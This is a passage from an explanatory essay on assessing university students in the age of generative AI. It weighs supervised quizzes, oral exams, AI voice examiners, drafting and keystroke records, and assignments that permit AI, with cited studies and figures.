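A short supervised quiz soon after each piece of work would shorten the delay. Chunliang Yang and colleagues (2021) pooled 222 studies of classroom quizzes and found an average learning gain of 0.50 standard deviations. In a large psychology course at the University of Texas, James Pennebaker and colleagues introduced a quiz at the start of every class. Students scored about half a letter grade higher than an earlier cohort on questions that both had answered. The cohorts may have differed in other ways. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether quizzes stop students from delegating work to AI.

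The quiz also has to require the right kind of thinking, since practice recalling dates does little to improve students' arguments. When the history students hand in their Reformation essays, the lecturer could give them ten minutes to write down the best evidence against their own thesis and why they rejected it. Students who wrote their own essays should find this easy, while those who had a chatbot do it would at least have to study what it wrote. Quizzes like this can carry few marks and need less security than a final exam, so they wouldn't undo the savings from having fewer big exams.

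Supervised writing time goes further because students do part of the practice in the room. Suppose a seminar group of 20 writes the essay in three two-hour sessions, on computers without internet access. One member of staff can supervise all six hours, which is 18 minutes of staff time per student. But if the course has only 20 hours of seminars, the essay takes up 30% of them. Students could also arrive with an outline from a chatbot, so the lecturer would need to have them plan the argument in the room as well as write it.

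Earlier feedback could help students who have misjudged how much they are learning. A lecturer could set a short unaided exercise in the third week and return the mark beside the coursework mark. A student with 75 for the essay and 45 for the exercise would be warned in time to act, although a nervous student might show the same gap without having used AI. In the Chinese county, the education bureau already held both sets of marks, and a teacher who compared them could have started asking questions months before the entrance exams.

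## Oral examinations

A lecturer can also test the thinking behind an essay by asking the student about it. Universities have examined people this way since the Middle Ages, and the method works without detection software. But it takes a lot of staff time, and some students find it much harder than others to show what they know by talking.

### Three formats

In a viva (*viva voce*), the student defends work they have already handed in, as doctoral students do with a thesis. An interactive oral is a structured conversation, often about a realistic situation. For example, the history student might advise a museum that wants to tell visitors that printing caused the Reformation. The examiner prepares the opening questions and marking criteria, then follows up on the student's answers. A spot check takes about five minutes and tests only whether the student understands what they submitted.

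A lecturer can question a random sample of students about their essays instead of the whole class. If the lecturer picks a fifth of the class at random after each of five essays, each student has a 67% chance of being questioned at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). This might deter students from delegating their essays to AI, and it takes less time than questioning everyone, but it doesn't produce an oral mark for every student.

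### Four questions about one essay

Suppose the essay concludes that printing helped cause the Reformation, mainly because towns with presses turned Protestant more often. It also mentions that these towns may have been richer.

| Examiner's question | A student who reasoned might say | A student who delegated might say |
|---|---|---|
| What is your main evidence? | Towns with presses turned Protestant more often. | The same |
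| Why does it matter if those towns were richer? | Wealth could have brought both the press and the new religion. | Rich people could buy more books. |
| Suppose they turn out to have been no richer. What happens to your argument? | It gets stronger, but the towns might have differed in other ways. | It gets weaker, because wealth was one of my points. |
| Suppose most presses arrived after the towns had converted? | Then they can't have caused those conversions, and I'd have to rethink my conclusion. | Printing spread ideas quickly. |

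Anyone who has read the essay can answer the first question. The last two change the facts, so the student has to apply the argument rather than just repeat it. The examiner could also ask about any notes or earlier drafts the student has.

A student who delegated the essay and then studied it thoroughly might answer all four. They would have learned something about the argument, but not how to find the sources or build a case from them. Honest students can also do badly. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed automated tests struggled to explain their own code. A poor answer is therefore evidence that a student doesn't understand the work, but not proof that they didn't write it.

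### Does expecting an oral change how students prepare?

*The impact of high stakes oral performance assessment* (Iannone, Czichowsky and Ruf, 2020) studied two optional third-year mathematics modules at an English university, with 19 and 11 students. An oral exam replaced the written exam as the only assessment. In interviews, most students said they had aimed to understand the material and not just memorise it. Some practised by asking one another for proofs and making up difficult questions, and some took part more in lectures because they knew they would have to talk about the subject.

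Others worked through past written papers, as they always had, and realised afterwards that this hadn't helped much. Practice orals during the course seem to have shown students what to expect, especially when they could watch classmates being questioned.

Only seven students gave interviews after the exam, and two of the three researchers taught the modules. Students might also have worked harder because the format was new. But Czech mathematics students, who take oral exams routinely, also associated them with understanding, so novelty probably isn't the whole explanation.

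Neither group's interviews show whether students delegated less. An oral exam at the end of the year could come as long after the coursework as a written exam does, whereas a five-minute conversation the week after each essay would give the student a reason to think while writing it.

### How far examiners agree

Two examiners can hear the same answers and give different marks. *Marking Correlation* (Dubois and Lhotte, 2023) compared two teachers' marks for the same final project presentations in a master's course. The marks correlated at 0.76, but they differed by 6.3% on average and by as much as 12.5%. A difference of six marks could move a 68 into the top class of a British degree, which starts at 70.

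Examiners agree more when they use the same questions and criteria. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies in medicine and related fields. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and standardisation or training raised it from 0.49 to 0.82. An earlier review, *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, gives the reliability (consistency) of marks as 0.7 to 0.8 for structured vivas and 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured ones.

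A rigid script would rule out the follow-up questions that make an oral exam worthwhile. A reasonable compromise is to ask every student the same opening questions and mark all answers against the same criteria, but let the examiner choose the follow-ups.

Short orals have a further problem, because a student may happen to get an easy or difficult question. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that it takes about 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. By a standard formula, if one case has reliability *r*, then *k* cases have

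*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Needing 6 to 10 cases implies that a single case has a reliability of about 0.3 to 0.4, and three cases together reach only about 0.55 to 0.67. A lecturer shouldn't let a five-minute spot check decide a large part of a student's mark, but could use it to choose which students to question for longer.

Students who do well in orals tend to do well in written exams too, but the correlation is often weak. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found correlations from 0.10 to 0.74 between oral exam marks and marks in written and practical exams. They interpret this as a sign that orals measure different skills, such as clinical reasoning. That may be partly right, but inconsistent marking also lowers correlations. In one study in the earlier review, marks in a written theory exam correlated at 0.44 with marks in a structured viva and at 0.20 with marks in a traditional one, which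 suggests that inconsistent marking explains some of the mismatch.

### Staff time

An examiner who spends 15 minutes with each of 200 students needs

200 × 15/60 = 50 hours

and two examiners need 100 hours between them. Using two lets them compare marks, but doubles the cost.

The real figure is higher because students arrive late and examiners have to write things down. Sarne and colleagues cite a computing course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute orals each. The orals should have taken about 105 hours but took about 180, so each one needed roughly three and a half extra minutes. At that rate, each examiner of the 200 students would need 12 more hours. The lecturer also has to read each essay beforehand, but would have to do that anyway to mark it.

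Teaching assistants could share the work. In *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*, non-specialist examiners could tell good performances from weak ones when the cases, prompts and criteria were fixed. A non-specialist would find it harder to follow up an unexpected answer about sixteenth-century towns.

### An AI examiner at New York University

Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school, noticed that students who submitted thoughtful work often couldn't explain a single decision in it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes how they used an AI voice agent to conduct final exams for 36 students in autumn 2025 and another 37 in spring 2026.

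Students took the exam at home, at any time in a nine-day window, and recorded themselves on video. The agent asked each student about their project and then about a business case from the course. According to Fortune (2026), the agent gave clues to students who stumbled. Three AI models then marked the transcript on five criteria, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own. One of the models combined the results into a final mark.

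A $99 monthly subscription covered the conversations, and marking added about 29 cents per exam in the first term and 96 cents in the second. Without the subscription's allowance, the conversations would cost about 11 cents a minute. At that rate, 15-minute orals for 200 students would cost about $330, compared with $2,500 for two human examiners at the $25 an hour each that Ipeirotis and Rizakos assume. Writing a new exam also took four to eight hours.

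In the first term, the three models' average marks ranged from 13.0 to 16.3 out of 20 before they discussed them. Discussion raised the share of scores on which all three agreed exactly from 29% to 74%, though they could agree and still be wrong. The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 exams from that term. The instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model, but he accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them. He had seen the models' reasoning by then, so his acceptance is not an independent check. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they still need experts to mark a random sample without seeing the AI's marks.

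Students had mixed feelings, according to surveys they answered before getting their grades:

| | Autumn 2025 (30 replies) | Spring 2026 (32 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Said it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Thought the examiner was fair | 33% | 56% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer an oral with a human | 27% | 19% |
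| Would prefer an oral with AI | 13% | 25% |

Some of the improvement may have come from repairs to the agent. It asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns in the first term, compared with 11% in the second. The agent had also spoken in a professor's cloned voice, taken from a conference speech, and one student asked the team to "make it less mean". When told to choose a case at random, the agent chose the same one in six of its first seven exams, so students could have told their friends which case to expect. A program now chooses the case. The agent still interrupted students who paused to think, even after the team had tripled the permitted silence to 15 seconds.

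Students who take the exam at home also have an obvious way to cheat. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that a second AI could feed a student answers through an earpiece, and that neither the transcript nor the video would reveal this if the student spoke fluently. A secure exam therefore requires the examiner to control the room as well as the questions.

### Typed answers in a controlled room

Sarne and colleagues used an AI to examine 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The exam covered programs the students had submitted, which they had been allowed to write with AI's help. Each student sat at a locked-down computer in a room with cameras but no invigilator, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average.

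Automated tests of the programs did little to distinguish students, since the median score was 100. Scores for explaining the code varied much more. On the last exercise, these scores correlated with students' average grades across their degree (0.42), but hardly at all with an AI reviewer's score for the quality of the same code. This suggests that questioning students revealed something their programs didn't. However, grade averages also reflect general ability, so the correlation doesn't show that individual marks were right. The researchers also did not compare the AI with human examiners.

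Some results raised doubts about the marks. Students appealed the marks for their answers five times, and staff upheld all five appeals. When students retook an exam, usually because of a low mark, their score typically rose by 11 points. Some had probably learned more in between, but others may have been unlucky the first time. The AI reviewer also took points off 148 of 216 programs for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied.

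### Anxiety, stammering and second languages

Many students dread oral exams. Qi, Kim and colleagues surveyed students in 13 engineering classes at the University of California, San Diego, for *The impact of Oral Exams on Engineering Students’ Learning*. Before the exams, 56% of respondents expected excessive stress. Women expected it more often than men (64% against 46%), and students who were the first in their family to attend college expected it more often than other students (60% against 46%).

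Practice seems to reduce the stress of oral exams without eliminating it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of large computing courses in which stress fell after students' first oral exam. But all nine NYU respondents who had taken an oral exam before still found the AI one more stressful than a written exam.

Oral exams can also penalise students for stammering. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, notes that marking criteria often reward "confident delivery" or prompt answers, so a student can lose marks for a pause that has nothing to do with their knowledge. Extra time doesn't remove a speech block or the pressure of performing live. Deleting such phrases from the criteria would cost nothing, and Hurst wants universities to do so unless the course is meant to teach public speaking.

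He also suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions. These would ease the pressure, but a student at home could have AI write both the script and the answers. Typing answers in a controlled room, as at Bar-Ilan, would avoid live speech without giving up security, although the time limit could still disadvantage students who type slowly or need longer to compose an answer.

Students working in a second language may understand the Reformation well but need longer to explain it. Before the first NYU exam, several worried that the agent wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, one said the harder part had been "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The team added a live transcript so that students could correct anything the software misheard, but did not measure how often it misheard different accents.

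In *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024), students who called their spoken English weak averaged 9.5 out of 12 on the oral exam, compared with 10.2 for the others. The gap was about six percentage points, compared with four points on the written final, so the oral format may have added little to these students' disadvantage. However, the class had only nine students, too few to settle the question.

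Even with fair criteria, an oral exam can favour students who have spent years debating in class over those who have hardly spoken. In *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, Wright and Ji (2026) welcome conversation as a way of learning, but warn that universities are responding to calls for secure assessment by testing speech without teaching it. The educators they consulted recommend clear expectations, chances to practise and feedback. A history seminar could provide all three by having students question one another about their drafts and defend their arguments.

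### Business schools bring back the defence

Some business schools are already making the change. ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams* describes a September 2026 report by the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs an admissions test for business schools. The report draws partly on interviews with ten European deans. Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal has lengthened its thesis defences, and Frankfurt School of Finance and Management is bringing back oral exams and final presentations. INSEAD is developing an exercise in which students question an AI avatar of a character in a business case, and must ask the right questions to get the information they need.

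Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes the deans as experimenting. Pedro Oliveira, Nova's dean, is more confident and says that if AI wrote a thesis, it "will be obvious in 30 seconds". That may be true of a student who hasn't read their own thesis, but it is much less likely if the student has spent a weekend rehearsing with a chatbot. The report's interviews with deans can't show how often examiners would be fooled.

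Researchers could find out by randomly assigning students to either write an essay or have AI write it, giving everyone two days to prepare, and having examiners question them without knowing who used AI. A longer trial could give half the seminar groups in a course a short oral after every essay, then compare how well students in the two halves judge an unfamiliar argument without AI. None of the studies above did either, so the evidence that orals make students think more is still mainly students' own accounts of how they prepared.

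## Coursework that allows AI or records how the work was done

Exams and oral questioning test students after they have done the coursework, or after AI has done it for them. Teachers can also change the coursework itself. Some set tasks they hope AI can't do, and some ask students to show how they produced their work. Others let students use AI and try to mark what the student adds.

### Tasks meant to defeat AI

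A history lecturer who wants an AI-proof essay might ask how the Reformation changed a church near the student's home, or set a question that refers to an argument from last week's seminar. The student writes an ordinary essay and the lecturer marks it as usual, so the mark is sound only if a chatbot couldn't have written the essay.

A personal or local question rarely ensures that students do the work themselves, because they can supply whatever information the chatbot lacks, such as a few photographs of a local church or a page of seminar notes. Many applicants in Isley and colleagues' admissions study apparently used AI even for essays about their own lives.

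Difficult questions work against AI only until a better model comes out. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes an online workshop in July 2026 where about 70 computing teachers discussed their assignments. One teacher said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible. Another thought they were still possible, but that each might last only a semester.

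*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such questions can become easy for AI, although this wasn't its main aim. Between May and July 2026, the Google researchers wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, and kept those that at least one AI model on a panel got wrong. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try.

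OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored 84.5%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. Wrong answers fell from about one in six to one in 45. GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because its mistakes had helped select the questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the selection, scored only 87.2%.

Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers that remained, mostly because models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found leading models weak at visual reasoning, with a best score of 50%. In Kelly and colleagues' results, counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models, while people were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A lecturer could still defeat many models by asking the history student to count the figures in a crowded woodcut, but the task would have little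 to do with critical thinking.

The models also sometimes answered the original version of a well-known puzzle when a detail had changed. A teacher could alter familiar problems this way, but would have to test each one on the newest models every term.

### Drafts, version histories and keystrokes

A lecturer can ask for evidence of how the student worked. The history student might hand in notes on the reading after four days, a thesis and the best objection to it after a week, and a draft a few days later. The lecturer can mark each stage or just comment on it. Many word processors also keep a version history, and some specialised programs record every keystroke.

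*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) argues that marking only the finished product rewards students for bypassing the work. Records of the process are also useful for teaching because, as *AI Misuse in Education Is a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out, they can reveal misconceptions and inefficient strategies. For example, if a student's first set of notes confuses two historians, the lecturer can tell the student while there is still time to fix the essay.

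Records of how the work was done can also protect honest students. Faculty Focus' *Tracking the Draft* describes an English instructor who lets students open their version history to defend work that an AI detector has flagged. The instructor admits having only minimal evidence that this is workable. *Humanly* (2026), which introduces its own recording platform, argues that a history is more relevant here than a detector's score because it can show whether someone typed or pasted the text.

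However, a chatbot can write notes, a thesis and a rough draft as easily as an essay. When one teacher at the computing workshop asked students for transcripts of their evaluations of AI's work, the students had AI produce the evaluations. Another teacher suggested asking for a video reflection, which is harder to generate. But Akbar and colleagues report that the teacher leading that discussion had tried video assignments and found that students used AI to write the scripts.

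Keystroke records are harder to produce without typing the text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites studies where these records distinguished genuine writing from copying, and describes them as especially useful in supervised or computer-based tests. But Condrey (2026), who works for a company in this field, found in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that keystroke timing can show that a person typed a text but not that they composed it.

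Programs that also record edits have more to go on. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed students in an American programming course that required one. Provena records keystrokes and edits, so an instructor can replay how a student wrote a program. The course prohibited AI on programming assignments. Of 158 students, 73 gave usable answers:

| Statement | Students who agreed |
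|---|---|
| I would be happy to keep using Provena if it had no bugs | 70% |
| It made grading fairer | 67% |
| It deters me from getting unauthorised help | 51% |
| It deters other students | 37% |
| I worry that it could misread my normal habits as suspicious | 50% |
| I felt pressure from being recorded | 22% |
| It made me less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

The workaround students mentioned most was typing out AI's answer by hand. Earlier research in the same course suggests that this often leaves traces. Most of the students whose work instructors judged highly suspicious had typed it, but quickly and almost straight from top to bottom. That research doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. A student who reads a chatbot's outline on a phone and then struggles to turn it into paragraphs would leave a record full of real pauses and revisions.

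Instructors hadn't used Provena to accuse anyone, and students might have liked it less if they had. One of the researchers also designed the program. The 14% who became less willing to experiment are still a concern, because students learn to program by trying things that don't work. One student felt they "needed to be right the first time".

Young (2024) reports in *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* that some educators object on privacy grounds. A version history can show a lecturer every sentence a student deleted and when the student was writing. Reading 200 histories at five minutes each would also take about 17 hours per assignment. Tran and colleagues recommend telling students that staff will look at a recording only when they have a specific reason for suspicion, and treating anything odd as a reason to talk to the student. This saves time and intrudes less,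 but it gives up most of the feedback that made the records useful for teaching.

### Assignments that assume AI

A lecturer who allows AI no longer has to prove that a student used it, but still has to find something to mark that belongs to the student. The most common designs try to do this in different ways:

| Design | What the student does | What the lecturer marks | How a student can evade it |
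|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking first | Writes an answer, discusses it with AI and reports what changed | The answer, the conversation and the report | Have AI write the first answer and the report |
| Critique | Finds faults in AI's work | The faults found and the reasons given | Ask a second chatbot to find them |
| Larger project | Uses AI to attempt something too big to do alone | The result and an explanation of the choices | Have an agent do the project and explain it |

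### Thinking first and asking AI afterwards

Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried the first design, which they call constraint-first, in an American statistics course in spring 2025. Students thought about a problem on their own, used ChatGPT to test their reasoning, and then reported how their thinking had changed. They handed in their chat logs, and each assignment gave about five points for how well they had used AI, regardless of the quality of its answers.

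Fourteen students completed questionnaires and the Watson-Glaser critical thinking test at the start and end of the semester. By the end, they rated themselves higher on all ten questions about statistics and AI tools, and on most aspects of AI literacy. Their critical thinking scores didn't reliably change. The average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, rose from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions and stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments. With so few students, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same course would have achieved without AI. Still, the difference between the students' ratings and their test scores is a reason not to rely on how much students say they have learned.

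The chat logs suggest one reason the scores didn't rise. Most often, students pasted in finished answers and asked ChatGPT whether they were correct. Many then copied its reply below their own answer without visibly using it. These students had apparently done the work themselves, which is better than delegating it, but they weren't looking for objections to it. A few did more, including one who asked whether a short test that captured 84% of the variability in a longer one should replace it.

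Zahra and colleagues conclude that students will do more with AI than check answers if the marking rewards the quality of their questions. Their pilot gives little support for this, since it already gave marks for using AI and students still mostly asked for checks. Larger rewards might work better, but they would also give students a reason to have a second chatbot write the questions.

*Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (Zahra, 2026), a companion paper on the same 14 students, sorted 50 of their messages by how actively they engaged with AI. It classed 46% as passive review, 18% as direct questions and 36% as strategic dialogue, in which students test their own reasoning. When two people sorted the messages independently, they agreed on only 68% of them. In another assignment, which asked students to discuss hypotheses and policy implications with AI, most messages looked like dialogue,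 but nobody sorted those systematically. The wording of a task could plausibly make this much difference, and a course could test this by giving each version to a random half of the class.

Lecturers can also enforce the order by withholding AI at first. The experiment by Rotter and colleagues, in which a program decided when students could use AI, had a third group with no AI at all. Everyone read three short texts about social media and answered questions on them, then took a test without AI:

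| Access to AI while reading | Students | Average test score, out of 8 | Average requests to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 36 | 4.03 | 11.3 |
| When the program allowed it | 37 | 5.11 | 2.5 |
| Never | 32 | 5.25 | 0 |

Timed access was clearly better than constant access, but no better than having no AI. In the timed group, 43% of students never used AI, either because the program didn't offer it or they chose not to. The simplest explanation is that students with timed access learned more than those with constant access because they used AI less. The experiment doesn't show that asking at the right moment also helped. The researchers also strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever they could, so those with constant access may have relied on it more than they normally would. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so differences between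 sessions could have affected the result.

The best time to allow AI may also depend on the task. Rotter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of early or late AI access on a critical thinking task depended on how much time people had. In the Berlin trial, making students wait for the AI tutor didn't help them. Older research on productive failure gives lecturers reasonably good support for requiring a first attempt before AI, but the evidence from studies of AI use is still limited. Students working at home can also ask a chatbot before making that attempt.

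### Criticising AI's work

If critical thinking is shifting from producing work to verifying it, students should practise verifying. The history lecturer could hand out an AI-written essay on the printing press and ask for its three worst weaknesses, with evidence. A good answer might point out that the essay omits the possibility that towns with presses were richer.

Teachers at the computing workshop reported that AI now does introductory tasks so well that students find little to criticise. Teachers can ask a chatbot for deliberately bad work instead, but students at home can use another chatbot to find the faults. Their solution was to move the criticism into class, through debates, whiteboard exams and supervised exercises.

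They disagreed about whether students can criticise code before they can write it. Some thought reading code might become more important than writing it. Others compared criticising code to music criticism, which requires some knowledge of theory. One suggestion was to assign the critique first, let students fail, and use the failure to show them why they need the basics. Similarly, a first-year history student who finds nothing wrong with the essay might read the historians more carefully after a classmate finds three faults. The suggestion resembles productive failure, though Akbar and colleagues report no test of it.

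### Projects too large to do alone

AI can also let students attempt work they couldn't otherwise do. With an AI agent's help, the history student might compile records on 200 towns, including when each got a printing press, how rich it was and when it became Protestant. The student would then have to decide which comparisons to make and what they show.

In a programming course described by Akbar and colleagues, students built about half of a commercial system that had taken a hundred programmers roughly a year. The class spent ten minutes of each session negotiating what to leave out. The instructor concluded that he had really been teaching students to break a problem into parts. Two teams kept working on the project the following semester for no credit.

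A systems programming course with 700 students had less success. Students chose their own final projects, explained in writing how they had met the technical requirements, and recorded a short demonstration. Roughly half produced work that met or exceeded the usual standard. But marking took an enormous amount of time, and when the instructor finally looked at the code, much of it was poor. More students also failed the in-person tests. The instructor thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", rather than cheated.

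This is one teacher's account, and the higher failure rate could have had other causes. But it closely matches the Turkish trial, in which pupils who had used an unrestricted chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. Larger projects also cost money if students need powerful AI models, and those who can pay for better ones have an advantage. Some teachers arrange shared access or direct students to free models. Students who object to commercial AI on ethical grounds can use smaller models they run themselves, but these are often less capable, so marking the finished product would penalise those students.

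### Should students be assessed with the tools they will use?

The main argument for allowing AI is that graduates will work with it. An employer hiring a researcher wants to know what that person can produce with the usual tools, and an exam taken without them may be a poor guide. Working well with AI also takes skill in defining the problem, dividing it up, noticing wrong answers and putting the pieces together. If universities never assess these abilities, students have less reason to develop them, and employers can't tell who has them. A mark for work done with AI is, in principle, valid evidence that a graduate can do good work with AI.

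But that mark also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a chatbot alone would get 72 for the Reformation essay. One student, who would have scored 45 without AI, hands in the chatbot's essay and gets 72. Another, who would have scored 70 without AI, improves the chatbot's essay and gets 78. The gap between them shrinks from 25 marks to six, which is about the average gap between the two examiners in Dubois and Lhotte's study. An employer who hires the first student because of the 72 is paying for work the chatbot could do alone.

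A lecturer could give everyone the chatbot's essay and mark only their improvements. This would measure each student's contribution more directly, but a student working at home could get the improvements from a stronger model. The task would work better in a supervised room where everyone has the same chatbot, and the two-lane approach already permits this as a secure task.

Another objection is that people need knowledge to judge AI's work, and they may have to acquire much of it without AI. Most of today's teachers learned their subject before they started using AI. As Akbar and colleagues note, they therefore have little idea how someone builds the same foundations with AI from the start, or which struggles a student can safely skip. Teachers at the workshop thought AI was most useful to students who already understood the material. In the July analysis of the Middlebury experiment, the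 weakest students also seemed to gain least.

Both sides can be right about different parts of a degree. Employers need to know how well a graduate works with AI, but a first-year student who can't yet tell a good historical argument from a bad one isn't ready to show it. Teachers in one of the workshop's discussions generally favoured combining AI-supported coursework with closed-book exams, so that students would still have to show they knew the basics. The history lecturer could combine the two in one assignment. Students would use AI to compile the data on their 200 towns over a fortnight, then spend an hour in a supervised room with a printout of their data and no chatbot, explaining whether presses or wealth better accounts for the pattern.
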